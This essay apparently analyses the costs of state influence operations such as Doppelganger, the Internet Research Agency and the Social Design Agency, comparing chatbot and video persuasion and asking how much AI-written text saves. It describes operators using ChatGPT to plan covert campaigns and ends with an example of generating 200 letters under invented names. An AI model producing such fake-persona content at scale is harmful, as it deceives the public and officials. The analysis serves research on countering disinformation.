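Doppelganger paid an average of $3.22 per thousand accounts its advertisements reached. Each changed opinion cost $3.22 if the advertisements changed the minds of 0.1% of the people they reached, or about $32 if they changed the minds of 0.01%.

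Nobody measured the true share, but the clicks give a rough check. A click cost 65 cents. Suppose that everyone who clicked read the article, that it changed the opinions of 5% of them, and that 40% of those changes lasted. The price would be

$0.65 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = $32.50

The 5% is a guess, so the close match with $32 is partly luck. The advertising trial described earlier also supports the higher price, since it implied that American parties paid at least $33 per net vote on Facebook and Instagram, though in a more expensive market.

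The advertising campaign spends $32 for each opinion it changes. Free text would save about 15 cents of that, while an advertisement twice as persuasive would save $16.

### Chatbots against video advertisements

In one of the few price comparisons between AI and ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. Persuading a voter here means moving one more person to support a policy, since the experiments didn't observe any votes.

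In their main experiment, 5,198 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Another experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer model and three different issues. The chatbot again did no better than the advertisements.

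The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside an experiment:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, plus $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Even when a campaign uses AI conversations, almost all the money goes on finding people to talk to. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so by the budget-share rule a free model would cut the $3.68 by at most 1.4%.

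The comparison with video depends heavily on how much of each effect survives outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's experimental effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers used the 1% figure. They also used a price of $50 per thousand showings, which campaign professionals had quoted from the 2024 election, although Google's figures ran from $2.70 to $8.10. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect survived. They acknowledge both choices.

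| Share of the five-week effect that survives | Video, at $50 per thousand | Chatbot, recruited by unpaid Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

Reducing the chatbot's effect by the same percentage as the video's would understate it, because much of the reduction for video accounts for people who look away, and someone typing replies is paying attention. But if the median expert is right about video, it costs $7 to persuade a voter that way, and the chatbot costs more than that even with no reduction in its effect. The chatbot is cheaper only under the most pessimistic guess about advertising.

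The chatbot would probably also lose some of the effect it had in the experiments. The typical participant there sent four messages, but of the 102 people who started a chat after seeing the offer of $1, only 73 sent more than one. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73. Judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than the survey panel.

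Newer models are more persuasive, but even if the lasting effect of a conversation doubled, the price would only fall to between $24 and $37, still several times the $7 for video. Scale is a harder limit than price. Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 extra supporters. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the paid offer, and fewer than 1% had a conversation of two or more messages. Showing the offer to 130 million adults would gain an estimated 57,000 extra supporters.

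A covert operation could have fake personas send private messages to strangers instead of buying advertisements. It would pay for accounts and for messages that nobody answers. The price of this does not seem to be public.

### What disclosed budgets pay for

Leaks and court cases reveal some real totals:

| Operation | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Rybar's proposals for Africa | Up to $600,000 a year | Covert political campaigns, online and on the ground |
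| "The Company", a Russian network | $7.3 million for ten months of 2024 | Political and media work in Africa and Latin America |
| Internet Research Agency | $10 million in 2014 | Half probably went on wages for 600 employees |
| RT's payments to Tenet Media | $9.7 million | Mostly fees for commentators' production companies |
| Russia's draft state budget for 2026 | 731.8 million roubles, roughly $9 million | Promoting pro-Kremlin content online |

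The Rybar figure comes from OpenAI, which found a user asking ChatGPT to help draw up the plans. The services included running accounts on X and Telegram, an investigative website in two languages and paid publications in French-language media. Another proposal involved local agents and large events. These were sales pitches, and OpenAI couldn't find activity on the ground that matched them. A hundred handwritten posts a day would cost $16,000 a year, under 3% of the largest proposed budget.

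Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine* reports the Company's budget. The Company's agents worked to push the United States and France out of Africa, and in Senegal they drew up a scenario for a military takeover. The Company would have needed more than 5,000 posts a day, at 44 cents each, for posts to make up a tenth of its spending.

The Internet Research Agency is the best candidate for a large saving. Musser cites a *BuzzFeed News* report that the company earmarked half its 2014 budget for payment in cash, probably as salaries. If every employee had been a writer, AI with human review would have cut its total budget by about 36%. Many were managers, designers and technicians, so the saving would have been smaller.

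Tenet Media is the opposite case, and the Russian state also spends mainly on things whose cost cheap text barely affects. Traditional media take the largest share of propaganda spending in its 2026 draft budget, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Propaganda worth billions*.

### Pricing the Social Design Agency's plans

The total budget of the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, is harder to establish than its advertising bill. A leaked planning file gives a different way in. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates the file, which sets monthly production targets for eight projects aimed mostly at France, Germany and Armenia. They include a fake think tank and imitation encyclopedias. The file lists no prices, so the ones below are invented:

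| Monthly target | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and reports | 1,035 | $30 | $31,050 |
| Translated or edited articles | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Images | 1,700 | $10 | $17,000 |
| Videos, not counting versions for different platforms | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Short social media messages | 2,300 | $0.44 | $1,012 |
| Total | | | $64,062 |

Short messages, the only item Musser priced, make up less than 2% of this bill. Long articles, pictures and translations cost far more, and AI can now produce all of them. Doppelganger spent roughly $30,000 a month on Meta advertisements in 2024. If the agency still spent that much, content would be two-thirds of the combined bill, and AI could save most of it. The advertising model therefore understates what AI can save an agency that mainly produces content. The targets come from the agency's own plans, and the bill leaves out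 managers and security staff.

The agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in four months. At 44 cents each, people would have charged $14.9 million to write them, or $3.7 million a month, more than three times Project Lakhta's total monthly spending. Software could have written them for $81,000, plus $170,000 for accounts at 10 cents per 20 posts. The difference of over $14 million shouldn't be counted as a saving, because nobody would have paid people to write that many comments. AI made that volume affordable, which gave the agency a large number to report.

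### Why clients pay for campaigns that reach few people

A contractor can see which posts got no readers, but the client mostly sees what the contractor reports. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays for work that only the other can observe properly. The client usually ends up paying for whatever is easy to count.

Suppose a client orders a million comments at 50 cents each. A contractor who employs writers spends $445,000 of the $500,000 fee and makes a profit of $55,000. If the contractor switches to unreviewed AI text without telling the client, the profit rises to $492,600, while the client still pays $500,000 for comments that may be worse.

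Paying contractors for changed opinions would solve this if anyone could measure such small shifts. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a client couldn't use it to tell a good contractor from a useless one.

The Social Design Agency measured success by polls anyway. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a document in which the agency would count its German project a success if the far-right AfD reached 20% in the polls. The target for the National Rally in France was also 20%. That party won 31% of the French vote in the European election of June 2024, so the project would have met its target even if nobody had read a single comment. After the election, the agency claimed "a serious success" on social media. In the same document, the agency warned that far-right parties don't always help Russia,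 and gave Giorgia Meloni's support for Ukraine as an example.

The agency also counted exposure as success. Bouchaud and colleagues found that it tracked press coverage and reports by Meta and independent researchers to judge how well Doppelganger was working. A fact-check proves that somebody noticed a fake, and the client has no reason to suspect the fact-checker of flattering the agency. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked documents and concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position.

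More recent files show the same habit. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes internal reports on two false stories about luxury homes. The reports claimed more than ten million views for a story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille, and over 86 million for one that Ukraine's president had bought an apartment in Dubai. The files also acknowledged the fact-checks. At Doppelganger's advertising price, 86 million showings would cost about $272,000, so the claim makes the work look like a bargain. But a view count doesn't show the client how many of those people believed the story.

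If contractors are judged by press coverage, they have a reason to stage events that journalists will cover. In September 2025, a team left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. According to the leaked report on the operation, which ended with a long list of news articles, six people travelled there to do it. An operation like this needs almost no text, and its main costs are travel and pay for people willing to risk prison.

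The officials who supervise the work may not want bad news either. Sofia Zakharova, who works for Russia's presidential administration, praised a fabricated story about child abductions because "the Americans seriously published it". She appeared to oversee funding, and she waited for approval from a more senior official. Someone in her position has to justify the programme to superiors, and an honest report that nobody read the comments would make that harder. Monitoring the contractor doesn't help much. A colleague was already telling Zakharova how often the agency's director came to the office, but that doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded anyone.

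Some clients may be getting what they want. According to one leaked message, taking part in influence campaigns around the world strengthens Russia's image as a global power. For that purpose, an alarmed article about Russian propaganda in a foreign newspaper is a result, even if the propaganda persuaded no one. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a research centre in Helsinki, told Laine and colleagues that the effects may take years to appear. That could be true, but a contractor whose campaigns were failing would also want its client to believe it.

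AI makes it cheaper to report to superiors and clients, as well as to post. The Chinese police user had ChatGPT polish status reports, and the "Dark Clark" operators used it mostly to write to their superiors, as NPR reported. A contractor can turn a month of ignored comments into a fluent report within minutes. Investigators who expose an operation can make such reports less convincing by publishing its real audience figures. Calling it vast and sophisticated without those figures may help the contractor win more work.

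### Who gains most

The same $10,000 buys very different improvements, depending on how a group spends it:

| What $10,000 buys | Written by hand | Unreviewed AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement showings | 3.15 million | 3.17 million |
| Comments | 22,500 | 1.35 million |

States probably save the most money in total because they spend the most, but the wages of comment writers seldom limited their campaigns. One user claimed that teams in one province working on China's "cyber special operations" had tried open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, yet the reports still counted 300 operators there. China seems to have used AI to do more rather than to employ fewer people.

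Hired firms can keep the saving as long as their clients don't know what the work costs. Competition should eventually erode it, because a rival can run the same models and quote a lower price. This will happen more slowly where a firm wins work through political connections, as the Social Design Agency presumably does.

An operator who already has an audience gains more than the table suggests. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, so there are readers for each extra post or translation.

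Small groups gain proportionally the most from AI, because they often couldn't produce text at scale without it. At Cyber Front Z's pace of 20 to 25 comments an hour, one person would need 20 to 25 years of full-time work to write a million comments. AI removes that barrier but doesn't provide an audience, so two activists still can't reach a whole country with AI-written text alone.

Suppose a council's planning office normally receives 40 letters about a new road, and two residents want to send 200 more under invented names. Writing them by hand would take about 33 hours at ten minutes a letter. A model can produce 200 different letters in minutes for less than a dollar.
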